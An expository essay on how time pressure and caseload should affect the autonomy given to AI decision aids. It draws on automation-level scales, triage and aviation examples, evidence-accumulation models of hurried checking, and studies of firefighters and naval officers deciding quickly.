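# How time pressure should govern how much autonomy AI decision aids receive

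## What autonomy means for a decision aid, and two kinds of time pressure

A decision aid gives a person a diagnosis, a recommendation or a ready action for a decision that person is responsible for. Hospitals use decision aids to rank arriving patients by urgency, airliners use them to help pilots avoid other aircraft, and software teams use them to draft code changes. An aid's autonomy is how far it may go towards action without a person's agreement. It may be allowed only to advise, to act once a person approves, to act unless a person objects, or to act alone. Choosing among these levels becomes hard when people must make decisions at a higher rate, or tempo. At a high tempo, the people who are there to check the aid's output cannot check all of it.

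### One aid on two nights

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, shows the difficulty. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. It uses data that staff already record, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, to estimate a patient's risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission to hospital. It uses these estimates to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and the nurse may follow it or not. The departments handled 9.6% more visits in the six months after the aid arrived than in the six months before, with no extra staff, though this is a before-and-after comparison and several authors work for the aid's developer.

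On a quiet night this arrangement raises few worries. Triage nurses have three to five minutes for each patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a 2026 study. If the aid recommends level 4 for a man with a sore shoulder, the nurse has time to notice that he is pale and sweating, ask when the pain began, and move him up to level 2.

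*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of sorting casualties after an attack on a crowd, staged at a British training ground with 37 simulated casualties and no AI. The standard method, which relies on measurements such as heart rate and breathing rate, took a team of ten responders 1,500 seconds. Ten Second Triage, a short flowchart, took 377 seconds on average. Both put about 80% of casualties in the right category, though the standard method was tested on its own only once. The flowchart's ten seconds per casualty is the rate for the whole team of ten, so each casualty took roughly 100 seconds of one responder's time, including treatment. The last casualty who needed a life-saving measure, such as a tourniquet, got it after 1,377 seconds with the standard method and after 158 to 416 seconds with the flowchart.

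On a night like that, the AI score would still appear within seconds, but the nurse would no longer have the four minutes. The hospital could sort patients by the score alone, keep the nurse's decision and accept the queue, or switch the aid off because nobody has time to catch its mistakes. If staff haven't chosen beforehand, they will have to improvise.

### Ten levels and four functions

The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from research on remotely operated undersea vehicles and manipulators. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels for dividing work between the operator and the computer. Sheridan later simplified the scale, and the version below is paraphrased from *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003).

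| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
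| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

The triage aid sits at level 4. At level 5, the software would place the patient in the right queue once the nurse pressed a button. Engineers call this management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, the software would place the patient in the queue after, say, thirty seconds unless the nurse stopped it. This is management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.

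Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the nurse does nothing, even though the recommendation and the screen stay the same. A nurse who is too busy with a bleeding patient to look at the screen holds up every case at level 5 and lets every case through at level 6. The two levels may produce nearly identical decisions under light load, because the nurse looks each time, but they produce very different ones under heavy load. The length of the veto period also matters. If a proper check takes a minute and the period lasts ten seconds, level 6 is in practice level 7 with a delay.

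A single number per system can't show how autonomy differs between the system's functions, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. That year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each can have its own level of autonomy. In the triage case, the nurse takes the measurements, the aid alone estimates risks from them, the aid suggests a triage level, which the nurse may reject, and people move the patient. The aid has almost no autonomy in the first and last functions and a great deal in the second.

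Inagaki's aviation examples of the four functions show that designers already give automation more autonomy in some functions than in others when time is short. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, so that the noise does not distract the pilots. The computer alone decides what the crew will hear, so it has a high level of autonomy in acquiring information. Terrain displays analyse position and altitude and colour the ground ahead red, amber or green. Collision-avoidance systems select a manoeuvre but leave the pilots to fly it.

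A machine can also carry out a decision that the crew has made. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a terrain warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction would have prevented the crash. It would have taken no judgement away from the pilots, who had already decided to climb. A proposal to raise or lower an aid's autonomy under time pressure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which function the change applies to.

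### Deadlines and surges

There are two kinds of time pressure. Deadline pressure means there is too little time for one decision. A surge means cases arrive faster than the available people can handle at their normal pace. The attack on the crowd produces both, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur alone.

The collision-avoidance system is an example of a deadline without a surge. When two aircraft are closing on each other, the system issues an instruction, such as to climb, and the pilots should begin to follow it within five seconds. There is one decision to make, and two trained people have nothing more important to do. Inagaki places the system at level 4 because pilots may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, though they can seldom become sure in five seconds.

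Patent offices show the reverse. No examiner has to decide an application within minutes, but there are too many applications. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Software teams face a similar problem when AI agents write code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that producing more patches with agents does not increase the capacity to review them.

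Whether demand counts as a surge depends on who is available to handle it. The *Explosive Weapons Trauma Care Collective (EXTRACCT) Clinical Practice Guideline* defines a mass-casualty event as one in which the number or type of patients overwhelms the hospital, so a few badly injured people can amount to one in a small clinic. A surge can also create deadlines where waiting does harm. A patient with an open artery may die waiting for treatment, whereas a patent application in a backlog is only delayed.

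### How much time checking can save

Four quantities describe these situations:

- *a*, the time available before the decision comes too late;
- *d*, the time a person needs to decide alone, without the aid;
- *v*, the time a person needs to verify the aid's advice;
- *r*, the arrival rate, in cases per minute.

If *n* people are on duty and times are in minutes, there is deadline pressure when *a* < *d* and a surge when *r* × *d* > *n*. Only the second condition depends on the number of staff. Calling in ten more nurses can therefore end a surge at the triage desk, but calling in ten more pilots would not relieve the deadline pressure of a five-second manoeuvre.

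An aid helps with either problem only if *v* is well below *d*. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that if a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and a person with an aid spends *P* minutes specifying it, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking, the speedup cannot exceed *H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*). If checking takes as long as deciding alone, so that *V* equals *H*, the ratio is at most one however good the aid is, and any time spent specifying or waiting lowers it further. For the review procedure of GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional tasks, Lijo calculates that review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. A better model does not raise that limit unless its work is also quicker to check.

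A nurse who needs four minutes to triage a patient unaided can triage fifteen an hour. If reading and verifying the aid's score takes one minute, the nurse can handle sixty an hour with every score checked, but if it takes four, the nurse is back to fifteen at best. At four minutes each, checking the scores of thirty patients an hour would take two hours of work every hour. Naito's general condition is that the number of items multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' total time. When it does, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review.

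People can make the aid look faster by skipping the check. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, but leaves both errors in the brief, so whoever finds them will have to spend the 28 minutes that the second analyst saved.

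Verification here means a person's check of the aid's output against evidence other than that output. Taking the patient's pulse again counts, but reading the reasons that the triage aid displays does not, because they come from the same model as the score. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve joint performance only when they make the recommendation easier to verify. A highlighted path through a maze does this because anyone can trace it to the exit. In real-world tasks, explanations that list the features behind a prediction, which is roughly what the triage aid offers, rarely make verification easier.

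Verification can also be partial. The catch rate is the share of the aid's errors that checking finds and corrects. Lijo models the search for an error as having diminishing returns. The chance of finding one within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *κ* is five minutes, ten minutes of checking finds 86% of errors, five minutes finds 63% and two minutes finds 33%. Real searches will not follow the curve exactly, but it shows that a hurried check still catches some errors and that the catch rate drops steeply once checks become very short.

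Two terms help distinguish the causes of errors that slip through. Overreliance means accepting advice when it is wrong; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of advice that is right. Overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the machine. Automation bias is a cognitive tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists it as one of several mechanisms behind overreliance. The terms are used loosely, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely, which merges the two.

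The distinction matters because a deadline can produce overreliance without any bias. A nurse who knows the score may be wrong and wants to check it, but has only eight seconds, will sometimes accept a wrong score. More time would help that nurse, but it might do little for a colleague who has stopped checking scores. Instructions to be careful may not help that colleague much either. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training does not prevent it.

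### Reduce, increase or restructure

The first of three possible responses to a rising tempo is to reduce the aid's autonomy. When *v* exceeds the time available, the aid's mistakes reach the patient unchecked, and a formal right of approval may not prevent this. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) found that airline pilots often failed to notice conflicts in the actions they were asked to approve, especially under time pressure. If approval is not a real check when errors do the most damage, it is safer to lower the aid's autonomy to level 4 or below, at least for irreversible actions.

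The case for increasing autonomy starts from the same shortage of time. Requiring approval from someone who cannot give it in time delays action, and delay kills people too. If the aid errs less often than a hurried person does, waiting for that person adds both delay and errors. Lijo's model gives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves, about 0.85% in an example where each missed error takes ten hours to put right. Showing with 95% confidence that an aid errs less often than that would take 352 audited outputs in a row without a mistake, all on the same kind of task. A hospital could collect those on quiet nights, but they probably would not count as the same kind of task as triage after a bombing.

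Both answers move authority up or down a scale and change nothing else. Inagaki uses the term adaptive automation for automation that shifts in this way as events or workload change. The third answer is to restructure the work, since *v*, *r* and *n* are not fixed. Ten Second Triage does this by replacing one slow judgement with a quick rough one and leaving the finer sorting for later. In two of Park and colleagues' staged runs, ambulance crews did a second round with the standard method after triage with the flowchart. That round took 900 and 1,020 seconds, compared with 1,500 when a crew used the standard method without an earlier round. The two rounds together still finished sooner than the standard method alone, although twenty responders instead of ten made the first pass.

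Naito would instead cap how much material enters review in a given period. That suits a patent office, which can make applicants wait. An emergency department can't control how fast patients arrive, so it has to change its staffing or shorten each check.

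## How people trade accuracy for speed

People usually make more mistakes when they spend less time on a check or other decision. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Bumblebees and ants choosing a nest show the same pattern.

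### Hurrying people in the laboratory

The easiest way to produce the tradeoff is to tell people to favour speed or accuracy. Instructions have large effects, but each person decides what "fast" means, and many drift back towards their usual pace. Payoffs are more exact. The psychologist Fitts gave people one point for a correct answer within a time limit and took away one point for a slow, wrong answer. To encourage speed, he took away half a point for a late correct answer and only a tenth of a point for a quick mistake. To encourage accuracy, he swapped those two penalties.

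Experimenters can also impose a deadline and sound a tone whenever an answer misses it. People know the limit beforehand, so they can settle for a hastier approach before the trial begins. Response signals prevent this by requiring people to answer when a signal comes, at a moment they can't predict, so the answer reflects what they have taken in by then. Heitz describes a comparison in which the same people did the same task under both methods. The results were surprisingly similar, though performance was somewhat lower with signals.

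Schouten and Bekker (1967) used sound cues to force people to choose between two responses within a given time. Pew (1969), in *The speed-accuracy operating characteristic*, replotted their results as odds, meaning the ratio of correct answers to errors. The fastest responses were at chance, with odds of 1 to 1. The slowest in the range Pew plotted had about 3% errors, or odds of 35 to 1. Between these extremes, each equal addition of time multiplied the odds by roughly the same factor.

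On such a line, the first half of the extra time raises accuracy from 50% to about 86%, and the second half adds only another 11 points. Pew concluded that accepting one more error saves more time when accuracy is high than when it is low. People who start out very careful can therefore speed up considerably before their mistakes become frequent, but each further saving of the same amount of time adds more errors than the last.

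### Evidence and thresholds

The leading explanation is evidence accumulation, in which a person takes in noisy evidence until they have enough to settle on an answer. The idea came from statistics. An inspector deciding whether to accept a batch of goods can test items one by one and stop once the results clearly enough favor accepting or rejecting it, which usually takes fewer tests than fixing the number in advance. In 1960 Stone turned this procedure into a model of human choice.

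Suppose an air traffic controller has to judge whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. In the version of the model known as the diffusion model, the decision runs as follows:

1. The controller begins with a running total of evidence at a starting point, z. If z = 0, the controller leans neither way.
2. As the controller watches, the total moves on average towards the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift. A clearer display or closer attention raises v.
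3. Noise of strength s pushes the total up and down along the way, because glances mislead and estimates wobble.
4. The controller answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds. At +a the answer is correct, and at −a it is wrong.

(In this literature v and a have nothing to do with checking time or available time, for which the same letters served earlier.) The chance of a correct answer is

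(1 − exp(−2v(z + a)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

and, when z = 0, the mean decision time is

(a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The time needed to see the display and press a button comes on top.

With v = s = 1, in arbitrary units, and thresholds at 1 and −1, the controller takes 0.76 units of time on average and is right 88% of the time. Moving the thresholds to 0.5 and −0.5 cuts the mean time to 0.23 and accuracy to 73%. The evidence is as good as before, but the controller now stops so early that a short run of misleading noise can push it to the wrong threshold.

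People seem to lower their thresholds under time pressure. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies that fitted such models to simulated air traffic control, ship surveillance and medical image reading. In every study that increased time pressure, people lowered their thresholds, whether deadlines tightened, more items arrived per unit of time or the experimenter asked for speed. Tight deadlines and surges in workload are different staffing problems, but both appear to make people settle for less evidence.

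Time pressure changes more than the threshold. When people classified ships from aerial video under tighter deadlines, they put in more effort, but the evidence they gathered was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. If haste also lowered the drift in the worked example from 1 to 0.8, hurried accuracy would be 69% instead of 73%. Boag and colleagues also report that people looking for aircraft conflicts become readier to answer "conflict" when time is short, which makes them less likely to miss a conflict but more likely to raise a false alarm.

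### Adding advice to the model

The model can represent advice as a shift in the starting point. If an aid recommends an answer, the person starts partway towards it and needs less evidence to agree than to disagree. There is some support for this in medicine. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, studied how novices and pathologists identify cancer cells in images. Boag and colleagues describe an experiment from this work in which a cue gave the correct diagnosis 65% of the time, and people's bias shifted towards whichever diagnosis it indicated.

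If the shift is 0.3, then z is 0.3 when the advice is right and −0.3 when it is wrong, and the formula gives the accuracies below. These illustrate a mechanism and are not data from real people.

| Situation | High threshold (a = 1) | Low threshold (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 73% |
| Right advice | 94% | 92% |
| Wrong advice | 77% | 38% |
| Person with an aid that is right 90% of the time | 92.5% | 87% |
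| Person with an aid that is right 80% of the time | 91% | 81.5% |

Time pressure barely reduces accuracy when the aid's advice is right, because the advice starts the person closer to the correct answer and so makes up for most of the missing evidence. When the advice is wrong, it starts the person most of the way to the wrong decision threshold, and time pressure cuts the share of the aid's errors they catch from 77% to 38%. Testing hurried people only on cases where the aid is right would therefore show almost no harm.

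When an AI aid is right 90% of the time, a person using it makes fewer errors than the aid alone if unhurried, but more if hurried. In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 100 mistakes. An unhurried person corrects 77 of them and wrongly overrules the aid in 51 of the other 900 cases, for a net gain of 26 correct decisions. A hurried person corrects 38 and wrongly overrules the aid in 69, for a net loss of 31.

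The weaker aid leaves more errors for the person to correct. When it is right 80% of the time, a hurried person corrects 76 of its errors per thousand cases and changes 62 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the person and aid together are still slightly more accurate than the aid alone. With these settings, the aid alone is more accurate than an unhurried pair once it is right more than 93% of the time, but for a hurried pair the threshold is 83%. Time pressure therefore strengthens the case for letting the aid act alone, even if the aid has not improved.

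These crossing points depend heavily on the size of the shift. In this model, starting at z multiplies the odds in favour of the advised answer by exp(2vz/s²). A shift of 0.3 gives odds of 1.8 to 1, which suits an aid that is right about 65% of the time, so the person in the example gives too little weight to a much better aid. The right shift for an aid that is right 90% of the time is 1.1, which is beyond even the high threshold. Someone who used that shift would follow the aid without looking at the evidence and score 90%. To do better than the aid, they would have to raise the threshold above 1.1 and take longer.

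More haste can improve accuracy. If the threshold fell to 0.3, the advice alone would reach it, so the person would accept every recommendation. The pair would again score 90%, three points more than with the hurried check at 0.5. A poor check of a good aid can therefore be worse than no check, at least when the person doing it underrates the aid.

### Advice as input and advice as trigger

Psychologists have fitted models of this kind to the decisions of people using an aid. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people, mostly in their early twenties and not professional controllers, to make 2,400 decisions each about whether two aircraft would come too close. They had eight seconds for each decision. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time displayed "conflict"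 or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft.

Participants were right 89% of the time without advice, 94% with correct advice, and 73% with wrong advice. Overall, participants using the aid were right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than either the person or the aid alone. Those who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice.

Right advice did not make correct answers faster, as they took 2.08 seconds versus 2.03 seconds on comparable unaided trials. But when people correctly rejected wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. If the advice had worked by shifting the starting point, right advice should have made correct answers faster. In the worked example, such a shift cuts the mean time at the high threshold from 0.76 to 0.59.

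Strickland and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which each possible answer has its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice could excite the total for the recommended answer by adding to it directly, or inhibit the total for the other answer by slowing its growth. They found both effects, but inhibition was much larger. They also tested a version in which the advice gave one answer a head start, which is close to the shift in the worked example, and found no support for it.

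The difference between inhibition and excitation affects how much autonomy an aid has in practice. Inhibition can't produce an answer on its own, because evidence from the display still has to bring the favoured total to its threshold, so the advice is one input to the person's decision. Strong enough excitation can trigger the response with little or no evidence from the display. The aid would then be deciding the case and the person would only be pressing the key, even if the aid's formal role is to make suggestions.

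How people use an aid's advice depends on how good the aid is. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time, again in conflict detection. People mainly treated the weaker aid as an advisor. With the stronger one, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice, and those who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. The abstract describes this as consistent with giving the aid "more autonomous influence over decisions". In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise the work so far as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation once it is better.

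This is sensible, since an aid that outperforms its user deserves more weight. But the person's independent contribution shrinks as the aid improves, without anyone deciding to give the aid more autonomy. The 2021 experiment probably also shows people at their most careful, because it had three conditions that a triage nurse seldom has: the scoring rule penalised accepting a wrong recommendation nine times as heavily as rejecting a right one, participants knew that the aid was fallible, and they got immediate feedback on every error.

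Task difficulty also affects how people use an aid. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes were more likely to seek an aid's help on hard tasks, and the aid influenced them more on those tasks. One reason, under the diffusion model, is that a given shift has a larger effect when the drift is low. In the worked example, halving the drift v while keeping the threshold at 1 increases the accuracy lost to wrong advice from 11 points to 15.

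Neither aircraft study establishes how a deadline affects decisions. In the first, people let the eight seconds run out in only 0.17% of trials, so the limit put little pressure on them. Strickland and colleagues inferred that an imperfect aid could be a liability under severe time pressure, because people are slow when they overrule it. If correctly rejecting bad advice takes almost half a second longer than deciding unaided, some of those rejections will be among the first answers that a tight limit cuts off. Testing this would require experiments that put aided people under such limits.

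### Other explanations of haste

The accumulation model with fixed thresholds has had rivals since the 1960s. In the simplest, fast guessing, people either process a case fully or guess at once. Under pressure they guess more often, so on average they answer faster but less accurately.

In *The elusive tradeoff* (1972), Swensson tested whether guessing explains the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by paying people for correct answers and charging them for time. In the first of three experiments, seven men judged which way a rectangle tilted when its sides were almost equal, in a ratio of 55 to 53 for the easiest pair. Every second cost them $1.38. All seven discovered that they could guess, and some did so for whole sessions of 350 trials by following a rule such as always pressing the same key. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because in the second and third experiments accuracy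 still varied with time after Swensson had removed the fast guesses. Experiments with response signals led to the same conclusion, since accuracy rises with time even when people can't answer early.

For someone with an aid, the obvious fast guess is whatever the aid recommends. A person who guessed this way under pressure would check some cases properly and accept the aid's recommendation on the rest. In the worked example with the 90% aid, a person could check about a fifth of the cases at the high threshold and accept the others unseen. This would take no more decision time than hurriedly checking every case, and the person and aid together would score 90.5% instead of 87%.

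In other models, the amount of evidence needed for a response can change during a single decision. *Of monkeys and men* distinguishes two forms. Thresholds may collapse over time, so that less and less evidence is enough, or a growing urgency signal may multiply the evidence, so that even a small lead eventually triggers a response. The two are hard to tell apart, and *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* treats them as equivalent. It cites work in which people answered with less and less confidence as a deadline approached.

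*Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* points out that collapsing thresholds suit decisions that have deadlines or vary in difficulty, because they stop a person from spending too long on a case that may never become clear. It is less certain whether people use them. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* compared six models and found little sign of a general collapse. Some participants seemed to lower their thresholds early in a decision, while others seemed to raise them.

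Whether evidence thresholds stay fixed or fall with time is disputed, and the answer matters when people check an aid. If thresholds stay fixed, a person takes longer on a hard case but demands as much evidence as for an easy one. If they fall, people decide the hardest cases on the least evidence, and those are often the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

### From seconds to minutes

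Most of this evidence comes from very short decisions. Laboratory choices typically take less than 1.5 seconds, and decisions in the applied studies that Boag and colleagues reviewed take two to ten seconds. The standard models fitted these longer decisions well. They also gave sensible results in simulations of tasks with mean response times of up to 7.4 seconds, even though the simulated decisions violated the models' assumption that a decision is one continuous process.

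Triage is different because a nurse may spend four minutes taking a pulse, asking about pain and perhaps looking up an old record, choosing each step in light of the one before. Boag and colleagues accept that the assumption of a single stream of evidence becomes less plausible as decisions get longer and involve more stages. A hurried nurse may skip a step, such as asking when the pain began, and no smooth curve will predict the loss of accuracy because it depends on which step was skipped. Experienced staff may also recognise a case at once instead of weighing two answers against each other.

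The point that haste reduces some people's accuracy more than others' probably does carry over. In the medical image studies that Boag and colleagues describe, experts extracted evidence more efficiently than novices, which in the model means a higher drift. Doubling the drift in the worked example brings unaided accuracy at the low threshold back to 88%, with a mean decision time of only 0.19.

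## How experienced people decide when minutes or seconds remain

Experienced people in a hurry often recognise the kind of situation they are in and do what usually works, without comparing options. The evidence comes from naturalistic decision making, a field that studies skilled people doing their jobs. In the accumulation model, a person gathers evidence for answers that are already available, but a fire commander has to come up with the answers too, and may come up with only one. A decision aid that presents options to compare therefore supports a step that many experts skip.

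### Twenty-six fire commanders

In 1985 the US Army paid for a study of how people make dangerous decisions quickly. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. The officers all had at least 12 years' experience, and the average was 23. They described 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and went through the decision points, the moments when the officer could have acted differently, asking at each what the officer had noticed and wanted, what else had been possible, and how long the choice took. Officers often couldn't think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves.

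The researchers sorted 156 decision points by how the officer had arrived at the action. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised the situation as typical and taken the typical action. Officers had compared options at only 18 points, just under 12%, and had to invent something new at the other 11. The researchers had expected commanders to compare just two options at a time. They thought this a radical guess, because standard theories had people scoring a full range of options, but it was too cautious. Officers made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute, and many denied having decided anything.

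Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week in bitter cold. The local chiefs had never seen a fire like it. They floundered for two days, stopped on the third to plan, and finally brought in consultants who saw at once what to do. One chief recalled that "our heads were like stone". The chiefs were experienced, but with other kinds of fire, so they deliberated slowly, like beginners.

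### The recognition-primed model

Klein and colleagues called what the officers did a recognition-primed decision, in which the expert takes the first workable action the situation suggests, without comparing it with others. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three versions of this process.

In the simplest case, the commander sees familiar cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, and recognises the situation as typical. The commander then knows which cues to keep watching, which goals are realistic, what to expect next and what usually works, and acts on that knowledge.

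The second version begins when the cues are unclear or an expectation fails. The commander stops to work out what is going on, often by building a story that would explain the facts. In the third version, the situation is clear but the usual action may not suit it. The commander imagines carrying out the action, fixes any flaws, and moves to the next most typical action if a flaw can't be fixed.

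A rescue from the fireground study shows the third version at work. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. Their commander needed a way to secure her, and he went through four options in under a minute:

1. The standard tool was a harness that straps on from the front. The woman was face down. He pictured turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and the crew, and he thought that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He rejected it.
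2. The usual alternative was a rescue strap, but it also went on from the front.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the strap and found none simple enough to talk the crew through.
4. He remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It could go on from behind and had one buckle. He pictured it working and ordered it.

He never compared two options side by side, and he did not find the best one. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards he realised that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer saw rope as a rescue tool. By imagining each action, he found what was wrong with the first two, but he missed the poor fit of the belt, and this method could not produce an option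 he hadn't thought of.

One officer may have saved his crew's lives by deciding in the way the second version of the model describes. He led his men into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues offer a plainer explanation. He couldn't diagnose the fire, but he knew how heat, noise and the effect of water would normally go together in the kind of fire he had imagined, and here they did not.

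### Forest fires and warships

Commanders compare options more when they have longer to decide and more people to consult. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, followed 17 commanders, with a median of 24 years' experience, during forest fires that took some four thousand people to fight. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour. At 51% of the 110 decision points, the commanders relied on recognition alone, both to judge the situation and to choose what to do. They compared possible actions at 45%.

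Part of the difference from the city fires comes from the scoring. In the forest study, an officer who weighed two readings of the situation no longer counted as recognising it, even if the action then came automatically. The type of decision also mattered. The commanders compared actions 38% of the time on firefighting and other matters within their own job, but 61% of the time on organisational matters, such as how to divide fires between teams without losing a claim on scarce crews. Taynor and colleagues think this is because the commanders had learned firefighting first and for longest.

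Naval officers have less time and worse information than either group. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 people who worked with Aegis, the radar and weapons system on American cruisers. They reconstructed 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. When the officers chose an action, 95% of the options came from recognition, and they compared several options only 5% of the time. However, 103 of the 183 decisions were about what was happening, for instance whether an approaching aircraft was a threat, and the action usually followed once the officers had settled that.

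### The USS Vincennes

Experts who act on recognition act just as quickly when they misread the situation. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats minutes before, and it destroyed the airliner only seven minutes after take-off.

The crew took the Airbus for an attacking fighter. One crewman reported an identification signal used by military aircraft, and another wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*, the ship's radar had worked well and investigators blamed the error on the stress of a first battle. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* also reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain.

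The recognition-primed model suggests how this could happen. A crew that has recognised an attack expects the attacker to descend towards the ship. In the burning house, the officer noticed that his expectation had failed, and he got out. On the Vincennes, the captain heard that the aircraft was descending when it was not, so he missed the cue that might have stopped him.

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, doubted that the crew's mistakes changed the outcome. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he said the captain already had permission to fire when he was told, 20 to 30 seconds before firing, that the aircraft was descending. Crowe argued that even without the report of a military signal, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile". If he was right, that early label did more harm than the later misreadings.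 But waiting for certainty was also dangerous. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, with two missiles before the ship's crew suspected an attack.

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers first tested experienced teams on existing equipment in simulated crises. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the teams confused one aircraft's number with another's and held on to their first judgement of a threat regardless of later information. Some also remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, the same error made on the Vincennes.

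The researchers then designed a set of displays to fit the way officers already made decisions. The displays showed an aircraft's past and current positions, the evidence for and against treating it as a threat, and the planned responses with the time for each. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

Eight expert teams tried an early version, each running two scenarios with it and two without. Early and midway through a scenario, though not towards the end, teams using the new displays picked out more of the aircraft that a separate panel of five experts judged most important. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less effort passing basic data around. They gave about as many warnings with the displays as without them. Officers thought the display of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but that is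 an opinion, and better awareness of threats does not necessarily mean fewer wrongful attacks. The test also could not separate the effects of the individual displays.

### How far to trust the interviews

Most of the evidence for recognition comes from officers' memories of their own thinking. A third of the fireground incidents were more than three years old, and people can remember a confused decision as more orderly than it was. The fireground researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way, and they inferred the degree of time pressure largely from the timelines.

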